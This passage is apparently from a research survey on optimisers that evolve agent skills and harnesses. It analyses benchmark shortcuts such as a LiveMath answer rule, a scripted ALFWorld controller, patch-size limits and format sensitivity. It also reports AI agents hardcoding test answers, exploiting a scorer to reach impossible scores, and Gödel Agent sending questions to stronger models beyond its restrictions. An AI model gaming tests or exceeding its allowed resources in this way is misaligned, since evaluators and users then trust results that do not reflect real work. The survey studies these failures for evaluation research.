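In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) came across the rule while studying whether an optimiser learns more from an executor's successes, its failures or both. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro each edited a skill document for their own use over at most ten rounds. The study used 36 LiveMath questions for training, 35 for validation and 106 for testing.

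All three winning skills included guidance on the recurring meta-option. DeepSeek's skill describes the option as the "canonical correct choice in many prompts". Liu and colleagues list this guidance among the skills' methods for comparing theorems and do not identify it as an artifact. The rule is unlikely to be a quirk of Claude Opus 4.8, since none of the three models was Claude.

DeepSeek first wrote the rule in round 4 but did not benefit from it until round 8. The first version scored 31.4% on validation, below the starting skill's 40.0%, so the loop rejected it. Versions in rounds 6 and 7 scored 14.3%. In round 8, DeepSeek combined the rule with a strict instruction to reply with a single letter, and the score rose to 54.3%. A version in round 10 that emphasized the meta-option more strongly scored 20.0%. Choosing an option that is always correct cannot lower the score, so something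 else must have gone wrong in the rejected versions. The most likely cause is that the marking program could not read some replies, since DeepSeek's edits repeatedly addressed empty and badly formatted answers.

The test results were mixed:

| Model | Starting skill | Selected skill | Reruns of the unchanged starting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 64.2% | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.4% | 20.8% | 23.6% |
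| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 42.5% | 43.4% and 40.6% |

Some branches of the experiment never improved on the starting skill, so Liu and colleagues tested it again for each of those branches. The scores from these reruns vary widely. DeepSeek's starting skill scored higher on its second run than the selected skill did, so the apparent doubling may be chance. GPT-5.5's fall is also within the range of its reruns, and its selected skill beat the starting one by 6 points on a separate panel of 100 questions, averaged over three runs. Only Gemini's gain looks clearly larger than the noise, and the skills from its other two branches also improved by at least 15 points.

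If the meta-option is as common in these 106 questions as in the whole benchmark, a harness that always chose it would score about 48%. Only Gemini's selected skill scored higher. The other two executors evidently had guidance about the option but often didn't follow it, or followed it and gave an unreadable reply. Finding the rule in a skill file is therefore weak evidence of how much it contributed to the score.

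Liu and colleagues also tested the skills on altered questions. They renamed the mathematical symbols, shuffled the options, added irrelevant text from another paper and demanded a different reply format. Gemini's skill kept a gain of 18.5 points on average. But none of these changes makes the meta-option wrong, so a skill that relied on it would look just as robust.

### Gains published before the artifact was known

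Yang and colleagues reported SkillOpt's LiveMath results before Ding and colleagues described the artifact. Each row below gives one executor's accuracy in plain chat without a skill, then with the skill SkillOpt wrote for it.

| Executor | No skill | With SkillOpt's skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 27.2% |
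| GPT-5.2 | 20.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.2% | 41.6% |

Because Ding and colleagues reused SkillOpt's split, the meta-option should be the correct answer to 42.7% of these test questions. An executor that chose it every time would score at least that much. Four of the seven executors scored less, so they cannot have applied the rule consistently, though they may have applied it sometimes.

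The result for Qwen3.5-4B is more suspicious. Its 52.0% is close to the 54.2% expected from the rule plus guessing, and SkillOpt wrote the "working default" rule for this same executor in Ding and colleagues' rerun. But the rerun used another model to write the edits, so the original skill may have been different.

For GPT-5.5, the artifact is large enough to account for the whole gain. If, without a skill, it chose the meta-option correctly 30.6% of the time, as GPT-5.4 did, then getting the rest of those questions right would add 29.7 points. The actual gain was 29.3 points. The match is close partly by coincidence, since the 30.6% rate is an assumption, and better mathematical checking could have produced the same gain.

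Two other SkillOpt experiments give conflicting evidence about whether the gains on LiveMath came from a simple instruction. In one, which used a different split of the data, a skill trained on a single LiveMath question brought GPT-5.5 to 59.1%, against 70.5% with the full training set. One question cannot teach much mathematics, so a good part of the benefit probably came from something short, such as a reply format or advice about the meta-option. In the other, Yang and colleagues trained a skill for GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it raised the LiveMath score from 35.2% to 78.4%. When they moved that skill to Claude Code, still with GPT-5.5 as the model, the score was 42.4%, only 1.6 points higher than without the skill. A plain instruction to choose one particular sentence should have worked in Claude Code too, so whatever helped in Codex seems to have been more complicated,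 or more closely tied to how Codex works.

Even if the entire LiveMath gain were spurious, SkillOpt's broader results would mostly hold. LiveMath accounts for nine of the 52 comparisons in which SkillOpt matched or beat every rival. GPT-5.5's average gain in plain chat is 23.5 points across six benchmarks and would be 22.4 without LiveMath. The artifact matters more when comparing optimisers on LiveMath, where a method could win just by finding the rule sooner or stating it more forcefully.

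*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AHE's, aims to reduce overfitting and reported an even larger LiveMath gain. Its optimiser proposes several repairs for each diagnosed failure. It accepts the best one only if it fixes more questions than it breaks and breaks fewer than a fixed limit. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the executor, SkillBoost raised LiveMath accuracy from 28.6% to 76.0%, while SkillOpt reached 49.6%.

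That acceptance test would not stop the meta-option rule, because the rule never turns a correct answer wrong on questions that contain the option. The small gap Lin and Liu's team report between training and test scores does not exclude this shortcut either, since the test questions come from the same benchmark. But the rule is unlikely to explain all of Opus 4.6's improvement. The gain of 47.4 points is about equal to the meta-option's share of the whole benchmark, so Opus would have had to get almost none of those questions right before and all of them afterwards. Two Qwen executors reached only 36.0% and 34.4% with SkillBoost, which is too low for them to have used the rule consistently unless the option was much rarer in their test set.

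Anyone with the saved answers from these experiments could measure the effect directly. A text search is enough to separate the questions that include the meta-option from those that don't, and any gain on the questions without it cannot come from choosing it.

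## Replacing the model with a script: household tasks in ALFWorld

The LiveMath rule bypassed the executor only on questions that contained a particular option. On ALFWorld, a set of text games about household chores, Ding and colleagues found that Meta-Harness had written programs that play entire games without calling the executor. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault or good engineering, and the answer depends partly on how ALFWorld generates its games.

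### How ALFWorld generates its games

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) was designed to teach agents chores in text before they attempted them in a 3D simulator. It takes tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark for simulated household robots, and adds a matching text game for each scene. The scenes come from 120 rooms, split evenly among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. A game begins with a list of the furniture and containers in the room, followed by the task. The player types commands such as "open drawer 5", and the game returns a stock sentence for each.

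Every task belongs to one of six types. Each type has two sentence templates, and ALFWorld picks one at random. Ding and colleagues included only three of the types in their 50 search games for Meta-Harness.

| Task type | Example that fits a template | In the search games? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a mug in cabinet | Yes |
| Clean and place | put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin | Yes |
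| Heat and place | heat some potato and put it in fridge | Yes |
| Cool and place | put a cool tomato in microwave | No |
| Pick two and place | find two remotecontrol and put them in armchair | No |
| Examine in light | examine the alarmclock with the desklamp | No |

The text games use a small, fixed vocabulary. The image detector that Shridhar and colleagues trained for the matching 3D scenes recognises 73 classes of object, and in the text games a sink is always a "sinkbasin". The rules are also regular: a microwave heats things, a fridge cools them and a sink or basin cleans them, each with a single command. If a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens".

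In many experiments, the agent also receives a list of every command that the rules allow at that moment. *HeMeR* (2026), a paper on memory for household agents, gives an average of about 30 commands per step. The harnesses that Meta-Harness wrote receive this list too, so they never have to compose a command. Shridhar and colleagues had trained agents with such a list, but the agents quickly overfitted without learning what objects are for and completed no tasks in the 3D simulator.

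### The benchmark makers' own script

In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based script that plays ALFWorld, for their agent to imitate. They did this because reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for finished tasks, was impractical when the agent had to write its commands one token at a time. They estimated its chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random as about $7 \times 10^{-44}$.

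For a heating task, the expert finds the object, picks it up, finds the microwave, heats the object, finds the destination and puts the object there. It completes these subgoals in order, adjusting to the game's feedback. Shridhar and colleagues describe designing such experts for ALFWorld as "relatively straightforward".

It is therefore no surprise that a program can play these games. The researchers wanted to know how much a neural network could learn from the expert. They trained their agent, BUTLER, on all six task types together, and it solved 40% of the text games in familiar rooms and 37% in new ones.

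### A controller with no model calls

The executor, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved none of the 50 search games inside the starting harness. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, expanded that harness from 66 to 503 lines of code, not counting blank lines and comments. The expanded harness contains no calls to the executor, and it solved all 50 games. It also solved 112 of the 120 games (93.3%) in the held-out test set.

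The program contains a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, patterns for reading the task sentence, fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning, and a check that stops it from going round in circles. In outline, it works like this:

```python
PLACES = {"tomato": ["fridge", "countertop", "diningtable"], ...}
APPLIANCE = {"cool": "fridge", "heat": "microwave", "clean": "sinkbasin"}

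def next_command(task, state, allowed):
    verb, thing, target = match_template(task)
    if not state.has_picked_up(thing):
        return search(PLACES[thing], state, allowed)
    if verb in APPLIANCE and not state.finished(verb):
        return treat(thing, APPLIANCE[verb], allowed)
    return deliver(thing, target, allowed)
```

For the task "put a cool tomato in microwave", the letters "cool" select the fridge recipe, and the patterns identify the tomato as the object and the microwave as the destination. The table lists the fridge first among the places to look (another excerpt that Ding and colleagues print starts with the countertop). So the program chooses "go to fridge 1" from the allowed commands and then "open fridge 1".

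Suppose the game's reply lists only an egg and a lettuce. The program goes to the countertop, finds "tomato 1" in the next reply and takes it. It then returns to the fridge and chooses "cool tomato 1 with fridge 1". Finally, it goes to the microwave, opens it and puts the tomato inside, which wins the game.

The program keeps track of what each reply mentions instead of memorising the 50 games, so it can play in a new room with the tomato in a new place. A fixed list of moves could not do this. When Shridhar and colleagues tested an agent that received no observations in the 3D simulator, it completed no tasks.

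### Changes that would break the controller

If the task were "chill the tomato and put it in the microwave", the program would skip the fridge recipe because "chill" does not contain the letters "cool", and it would at best deliver an uncooled tomato. If the task were to put wheat bread in a cabinet, the test that Ding and colleagues publish would send the bread to the microwave first, because "wheat" contains "heat".

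Real requests often don't match the templates. When people described the ALFRED tasks in their own words, they used 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates lack, including "chill", "rinse" and "refrigerator". When Shridhar and colleagues gave these descriptions to BUTLER in the 3D simulator, its success rate fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. BUTLER started from a pretrained language model's representation of words, while the controller has only its lists and patterns. Some of those patterns are slightly broader than the benchmark requires. One matches "find a mug and place it on the shelf", which fits none of ALFWorld's templates.

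Renaming the commands would also be a problem for a script. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed ALFWorld's actions, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, while keeping the tasks the same and describing every action in the prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 46% with the original names, 47% with the synonyms and 52% with the symbols. After fine-tuning on recorded games with the original names, it scored 51%, 36.5% and 37.5% respectively. A general model can evidently work from the descriptions, and even one fine-tuned on the old names keeps much of its ability. Gu and colleagues did not test evolved harnesses, but a program that looks for "cool tomato 1 with fridge 1" cannot use a description of a renamed command.

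The recipes would also fail if the rules changed. In a kitchen with a broken microwave and a working stove, the controller would keep looking for a microwave. New rooms and object positions, which are most of what varies between ALFWorld games, don't affect it.

### Larger executors and SkillOpt's prose version

Meta-Harness reached 100% on the search games with all five executors tested, and Ding and colleagues attribute over 90% of each gain to shortcuts. The harness for Qwen3.5-2B also makes no model calls. The harnesses for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contain similar knowledge about ALFWorld in prompts, templates and fixed rules.

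Ding and colleagues don't explain this difference, but the starting scores suggest a reason. The two smallest executors won none of the 50 games, so the proposer had no successful behaviour to build on. Qwen3.5-4B already won 20 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B won 31, so advice and a few rules could make up the rest.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the evolved harness and its new rules won every game used in the search but scored lower than the starting harness on the held-out games. Rules that help a weak model may hinder a stronger one, although a single search run is weak evidence for that.

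SkillOpt can edit only a document of advice, so it cannot remove the executor. Its skill for Qwen3.5-4B gives the same recipes in prose: take the object, go to the fridge, cool the object, go to the destination and place it. The skill also lists where to look for food, and that advice ends with the remark "this is exactly how the lettuce task was lost", referring to one failure in the search games.

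Some of the skill is useful to anyone playing the game. For example, it tells the executor not to repeat a command after the reply "Nothing happens", because some condition for the command is missing. Ding and colleagues include simulator rules like this among the shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues, however, count learning what a tool's output means as adaptation, and this rule seems to fit that description better. The location lists fit it less clearly, since they depend on where ALFWorld's makers tend to put things.

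### Where the rules came from

The controller has a recipe for cooling, although none of the search games involved cooling. Three of the six task types were missing from the search games, and those types made up 75 of the 120 held-out games. The controller lost eight games in total, so it won at least 67 of the 75.

Ding and colleagues suspect that the proposer remembered ALFWorld from its training data. The cooling recipe alone would be weak evidence for this, because it is common knowledge that fridges cool food. The proposer may also have seen the command in the transcripts, since the game lists every allowed action and an executor may have carried some food to the fridge. It could then have checked a guess against the total score on the 36 validation games, which covered all six task types.

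The lamp tasks are harder to explain without prior knowledge of ALFWorld. To "examine the alarmclock with the desklamp", a player must pick up the clock, find the lamp and switch it on while still holding the clock. This convention is hard to guess from the instruction. The controller lost eight games in all, so it won at least 17 of the 25 lamp tasks in the test set. Unless the starting harness or some other file explained the convention, it most likely came from the proposer's training data.

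Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. One test would be to run the same search on a newly written game with invented appliances and unfamiliar conventions, and see whether the proposer still covers task types missing from the search games.

### An earlier case: the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player receives four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) used the game to test the reasoning of language models.

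*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can rewrite its own code, including the code that does the rewriting. In one run on the Game of 24, the agent began with a solver that used a language model to produce the answer. After six failed attempts to improve this solver, the agent replaced it with a search program, which reached 100% accuracy.

The program combines two of the numbers, puts the result back with the others and repeats until one number remains. With four numbers, there are at most

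$$(4 \cdot 3 \cdot 4)(3 \cdot 2 \cdot 4)(2 \cdot 1 \cdot 4) = 9{,}216$$

ways to do this, counting each ordered pair and each of the four operations. A computer can try them all almost instantly. The problem is easy even by the standards of search problems. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) found that a search could skip 88.2% of the game's states on average.

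In several other runs, the agent kept the model-based solver and improved it. Checking the model's answers with code added over 10% to performance, and retrying with extra data added over 15%. Yin and colleagues present the switch to search as a strength, because the agent was free to choose whatever method suited the task.

When Yin and colleagues lifted the agent's restrictions on four other benchmarks, it also sometimes bypassed its assigned model by sending questions to stronger ones such as GPT-4o. Its accuracy on a set of multilingual mathematics problems was 90.6% without restrictions and 64.2% with them. Yin and colleagues note that the unrestricted version beat every rival method, but they offer the restricted version as the fair comparison.

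Neither the search program's score on the Game of 24 nor the controller's score on household chores measures a language model's reasoning. The search program is still the better solution to its task, because it will find an answer for any four numbers that have one, while the controller depends on particular sentences and appliances.

### Is bypassing the model a fault?

The best evidence for scripts comes from *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs to play 16 single-player text games. The programs called no model during play and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings cost about $640.

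The programs' lead over GPT-5.2 is small. They did better on three games, worse on five and tied on eight, and GPT-5.2 at high effort played each game only five times. Still, matching it at almost no cost would be a good result for anyone who wants to play these games. Lou and colleagues also made some games harder by removing the lists of available moves, the kind of help the ALFWorld controller relies on.

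Each script in these experiments works for only one game. For two-player games, the researchers kept the model because they considered a complete program much harder to write when a good player has to anticipate an opponent. The code only checked whether the model's moves were legal.

Ding and colleagues take the opposite view and list missing model calls among the direct shortcuts. They are right that the 100% score doesn't measure Qwen3.5-0.8B's ability. The controller would score the same with a larger model, or with a function that returns an empty string. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* warns that evaluations often credit models with gains that come from the harness. Listing this result as "Qwen3.5-0.8B, 100%" would be an extreme example.

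If the ALFWorld score reflects any model's ability, it reflects that of Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the program. Even that is uncertain, because Opus may have drawn on what it remembered about the benchmark. In Lou and colleagues' work, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the code itself, so the scores at least show that it can program those games.

The 503-line script plays ALFWorld's text games very well, at almost no cost, when the tasks use the standard wording. As with the calculator branch, that may be enough for a user whose tasks always use that wording. But it is not evidence that Meta-Harness made a small model better at household tasks, or that the script could handle the way people talk at home.

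Critics can claim that the score is no evidence of either ability, but not that the program would fail in every less scripted household, because nobody has tested this. It would certainly mishandle the word "chill", but a programmer could fix that with a list of synonyms. Nobody knows how many such fixes a real household would need.

Treating every harness without model calls as faulty would also go too far. That rule would condemn the Game of 24 program, which solves the game as stated, and a harness could easily evade it by calling the model once and ignoring the reply. Measuring what the model contributes is more informative. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) builds an agent for the game Battleship in layers, with the model only in the last one, and records how often the agent calls it. For the ALFWorld controller that figure is zero, and readers who see it beside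 the score will know not to credit the executor.

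## Rules fitted to a benchmark's format, and fixes written for single tasks

The ALFWorld controller is easy to detect because its log contains no model calls. Most evolved harnesses still call the model, and a shortcut in one of them may be as small as a number in an if-statement or code written for one particular layout of search results.

### A warning at twelve lines

The patch-size warning comes from a Meta-Harness run on SWE-bench Verified, with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the executor. In outline, the evolved harness contains these two checks:

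```python
if added >= 12 or deleted >= 8 or repeats >= 3:
    warn("This patch is large for a bug fix. Trim it first.")
if last_command_was_edit and not files_changed:
    warn("Your edit changed no file.")
```

The second check is useful because a text-replacement command can finish without an error message even when its pattern matches nothing. A small model may then submit its work as though the bug were fixed.

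The first check depends on how long a fix should be. Ding and colleagues report that the proposer inferred the limits from successful and failed attempts on the search split, which had 48 tasks. Suppose a bug requires the same three-line safety check in four functions. The correct patch adds 12 lines, so the harness prompts the model to trim it, and trimming it leaves one function broken. Maintainers often want a new test along with a fix, and the test alone can exceed 12 lines. SWE-bench Verified grades patches with its own hidden tests, so leaving the new test out doesn't lower an executor's score.

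Besides the benchmark's short fixes, the model's limited ability may help explain why the successful patches were small. A model of this size probably solves mainly the simpler bugs, so the limits may partly reflect the model. A weak model that can't find the fix may also pile up useless edits, and the limit on repeats looks like a response to that. If so, the warning could help this executor in other repositories too. But the check cannot distinguish a long patch full of useless edits from one that the bug requires, which is a good reason to class it as a shortcut. The most informative test would use bugs whose accepted fix adds more than 12 lines.

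The size limits accounted for 23% of this harness's gain. For a larger executor, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the same optimiser wrote a check for replies that the harness could not parse, and Ding and colleagues detected no overfitting in that harness.

### When the search results changed format

OfficeQA is a set of 246 questions about the US Treasury Bulletin, and 143 of them mention a scale such as thousands or millions. Its search tool covers the text of 697 documents. Zhu and colleagues counted 66,951 unit statements, such as "In thousands of dollars", in that text, and a table directly follows 95.2% of them.

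The shortcut of looking for the unit on the line above the table would be less reliable than that figure suggests, because only 67.6% of the tables have a unit statement just before them.

The harness that told the model to keep a unit for every operand also loosened the search. The starting harness returned only passages that contained every word of the query. When at least four tool calls remained, the new one ignored common words and accepted passages with any of the other words. It also encouraged the model to start checking and calculating once the model seemed to have the values it needed.

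Zhu and colleagues suspected that this harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. In their method, CHASE, a second agent looks for format changes that make a gain disappear, and here it proposed gathering the units and notes above each table. The change they actually tested was narrower. It renamed and nested the field that holds the text of each search result:

```text
before:  {"text": "..."}
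after:   {"table_context": {"placement": "before", "content": "..."}}
```

The wording stayed the same. With the original format, the harness scored 8.16 points above the starting harness on the 49 search questions. With the new format, it scored 5.10 points below.

Each harness attempted all 49 questions twice, for a total of 98 attempts. The evolved harness went from eight more correct attempts than the starting harness to five fewer.

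A sample of 49 questions with two attempts each is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues later tested their final harness on 76 questions with three attempts each, and the 95% interval for its gain ran from −3.5 to 5.3 points. The interval for the smaller sample would probably be wider, and comparing two gains adds noise. The 8.16 points are also likely to be an overestimate, because the optimiser picked this harness for its score on the same 49 questions.

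Zhu and colleagues got better evidence from 24 new questions, which they used only after finalizing the format change. With five attempts per question, the new format reduced the harness's gain by 14 points, or about 17 of 120 attempts. The harness seems to be sensitive to the format, although 24 questions are too few to tell how sensitive.

The evidence that the harness relied on the position of units is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version that renamed the fields and moved the units and notes above the tables. The harness scored the same as with the renaming alone, with a 95% interval of about four points either way. It may not have relied on position, or renaming the fields may already have removed any advantage from the units' position. Separating these explanations would require a test that moves the units but keeps the original field names.

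The new field name may have misled the model, because it labels every search result as the context of a table and this harness encourages the model to stop searching when it seems to have enough. The failure would then come from a poor stopping rule and have nothing to do with where the Treasury prints its units. Zhu and colleagues present the unit explanation as a conjecture, and the 95.2% figure shows only that such a shortcut was available.

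Their experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, gives a similar result for another optimiser, HarnessEvolve. The harness it produced succeeded on nine more of 105 attempts than the starting harness did. After the layout of the bug reports and the order of fields in the tool output changed, the lead fell to four. The attempts covered only 21 tasks, so this result too only suggests that the harness's advantage is sensitive to format.

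### Fixes for single tasks

A proposer that reads transcripts can also write fixes for single failed tasks. Lee and colleagues mention two forms these fixes take in code, brittle chains of if-statements and hard-coded mappings to classes. In one of their datasets, the model must choose among 215 criminal charges based on a description of the case. A table in the harness that maps "pickpocketing" to theft would be right for any case, but one that maps a particular defendant's name to fraud would be right only for that defendant's case.

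They argue that overfitting of this kind is easier to find in code than in a model's weights, because a reader can see the if-chain. This is true of the defendant's name but less true of the patch-size limits, since the number 12 looks like ordinary engineering to anyone who doesn't know how long the benchmark's fixes are. A text search for names and phrases from the tasks, like the one Lee and colleagues ran on their Terminal-Bench 2 harnesses, would also miss these limits.

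People wrote such fixes by hand before optimisers did, as in the policies of STeP, the web agent that builds a profile address by adding "/user/" and a name. According to *SteP* (2023), the agent's own paper, WebArena's tasks come in groups of three to five with the same intent. A policy written for one task can therefore also solve the others in its group, so it applies to more tasks than a stored answer but far fewer than a general skill at using websites.

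The gain was largest on the Reddit copy, where success rose from 11% for earlier agents to 59%. On the other four sites in the comparison, it rose by 14 to 18 points. The paper's results don't show how much of the difference came from fixed policies, but the Reddit copy is also where Kapoor and colleagues found the address rule.

Small failure rates compound in long tasks that call on dozens of policies. If a task calls on $k$ policies and each works independently with probability $q$, the whole task works with probability $q^k$. With $q = 0.98$ and $k = 30$, that is about 0.55. An agent whose policies each have a 2% chance of breaking after a site's redesign would then fail nearly half of the tasks that call on 30 of them.

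Prompts and skill files usually show milder traces of single tasks. SkillOpt added a rule to its ALFWorld skill about where to look for all food, based on one lost game involving lettuce. One game is thin evidence, but the rule covers a whole class of objects and doesn't give the executor an answer. GEPA's page-long prompt includes the population of Madeira, which gives away an answer only if a question about Madeira comes up again. Neither example shows an optimiser storing a list of answers in a prompt.

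### Program repair and the tests it passed

Researchers in automated program repair ran into the same problem a decade before harness optimisation. GenProg, a repair system, makes many small changes to a faulty program and keeps those that help it pass more of its tests. A patch counts as a fix if the program then passes every test. GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real software.

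*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the reported patches for the 55 defects. For 37 defects, no patch produced the right output even on the tests used to accept it. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, so a program that stopped immediately could pass. The other 18 defects had a patch that produced the right output on those tests, but only two had a correct patch.

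| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | New system | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches that passed only removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. If a feature crashes on one test and no other test uses it, the program will pass every test once the feature is deleted. Some of these deletions removed security checks and opened new vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to show that deletion alone can produce passing patches. It did at least as well as the three older systems.

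The weak scripts are a fault in the grading, since a script that checks only the exit code marks wrong output as right. A deletion that passes a proper test is instead a shortcut, because the patch gives correct output on that test but fails when someone uses the deleted feature.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found no patches. They suggest that the changes GenProg could make may not have included a correct fix for those defects, or that its search may have been too inefficient to find one. Most of the defects caused only one test to fail, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than the unpatched program, and the scores could not guide the search toward a fix.

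Their result is a warning for harness optimisation, where removing a shortcut may also leave a search with nothing to find. The comparison is limited, though, because GenProg rearranged code at random, while today's proposers read transcripts, reason about failures and can write a correct fix from scratch.

### Coding agents that write in the expected answer

More capable models still sometimes write code to fit the tests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the test cases in a file the agents could read. Of the 145 problems with clear instructions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 hardcoded the test answers on three, Codex with GPT-5 on one, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none.

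The other nine problems had faulty tests. One asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its test accepted only one pair, which for the simplest input was 20250126 and 1. No honest method would produce that pair. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the large increase for all three suggests that bad tests cause a lot of hardcoding.

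Claude Code more often wrote partial solutions. One tried every possibility for inputs up to three and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that the answer to most large cases was probably 0. Gabor and colleagues classed 30 of its 145 solutions as such heuristics. Only six of the 30 passed all the visible tests, and three of those also passed the hidden ones.

These agents each wrote one solution, without searching over candidates. An optimiser that ranked programs by the visible tests would discard the 24 that failed and keep the six that passed, so the heuristics that best fit those tests would be more common among the programs it kept.

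Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, did run such a search. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. No valid packing can come close to 3, because the circles' total area cannot exceed that of the square:

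$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

When GPT-5.2-codex wrote the programs and nothing checked for cheating, the highest recorded score was above ten billion. A program can get such a score only by exploiting a fault in the scoring or interfering with it. This is a more serious failure than a shortcut, and a simple upper limit on the score catches it.

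Ishibashi and colleagues also had a second model read each program and reject those that exploited the scoring. It flagged 7.8% of GPT-5.2-codex's programs, or 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, and none from the smaller GPT-5.1-codex-mini. They conclude that more capable models cheat more, but the evidence is slight, with only two models and two runs per condition, and Gabor and colleagues found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less. The percentages also rely on the judgment of a small model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini itself, and they combine programs that returned expected outputs with programs that attacked the scorer.

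For this task, it is hard to say what would count as hardcoding. A program that only prints the positions and radii of 26 circles is a complete solution if the circles fit, no matter how the numbers were found. It becomes a shortcut only if someone presents it as a general method for packing circles, since it doesn't produce a packing for 27.

### Heuristics fitted to one family of problems

Bin packing is a better test of general methods because a program must handle many different inputs. In the online version, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before seeing the next. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A simple traditional rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

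FunSearch, an early system in which a language model rewrites the best programs found so far, evolved a bin-packing rule for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution. The rule did well on such items, but not on every set. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which introduced a rival system called EoH, tested both systems' rules on sets of 1,000 items with a bin capacity of 500. FunSearch's rule did worse than two handcrafted rules. EoH's rule used only 2.13% more bins than the theoretical minimum.

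EoH's result has a similar weakness. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) points out that EoH's test sets held five instances each, with item sizes drawn from the same distribution as in the search. It tests five rules written by language models on much larger and more varied collections and maps where each one does well. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) summarises these tests as showing that many of the evolved rules overfit and generalise poorly beyond narrow clusters of instances.

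Like the patch-size limits, these rules fit the statistics of the examples that the search happened to use. They contain no stored answers or references to particular instances. They can help a warehouse whose parcels follow the same distribution. Anyone with different parcels would do better to start with the best-fit rule and switch only if the evolved rule uses fewer bins on their own parcels.

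## Why held-out tasks catch some shortcuts and miss others

EoH's bin-packing rule showed its weaknesses only when it was tested on items unlike those used in its search. Most evolved harnesses have been tested on held-out tasks from the same benchmark used in their search, which is an easier test.

Testing on held-out tasks removes the luck in a search score. Out of many candidates, the one with the highest search score usually owes part of that score to chance, and it is unlikely to be as lucky on new tasks. The test also exposes shortcuts that work only on specific tasks, but it misses those that work across the whole benchmark.

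### How far off the best score can be

Suppose someone writes a harness $H$ and only then draws $n$ tasks at random from a large population. Let $\mu(H)$ be the harness's expected reward over the whole population and $S(H)$ its score on the $n$ tasks. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large error:

$$P\big(|S(H) - \mu(H)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

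An optimiser scores $k$ harnesses and keeps the best, so one misleading score among the $k$ can spoil the choice. The chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the $k$ separate chances. This is the union bound, and it gives

$$P\big(\text{some } |S(H_i) - \mu(H_i)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, state this bound for classifiers fixed before the data arrive. Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solving for the error gives

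$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table uses a $\delta$ of 0.05, which means 95% confidence.

| Harnesses scored | Tasks | Error can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 (LiveMath's test split) | 12 points |
| 1 | 35 (LiveMath's search split) | 23 points |
| 20 | 35 | 31 points |
| 1,000 | 35 | 39 points |
| 60 (a typical Meta-Harness run) | 89 (Terminal-Bench 2) | 21 points |

The error depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding candidates increases it slowly. The number of tasks has a larger effect, and halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

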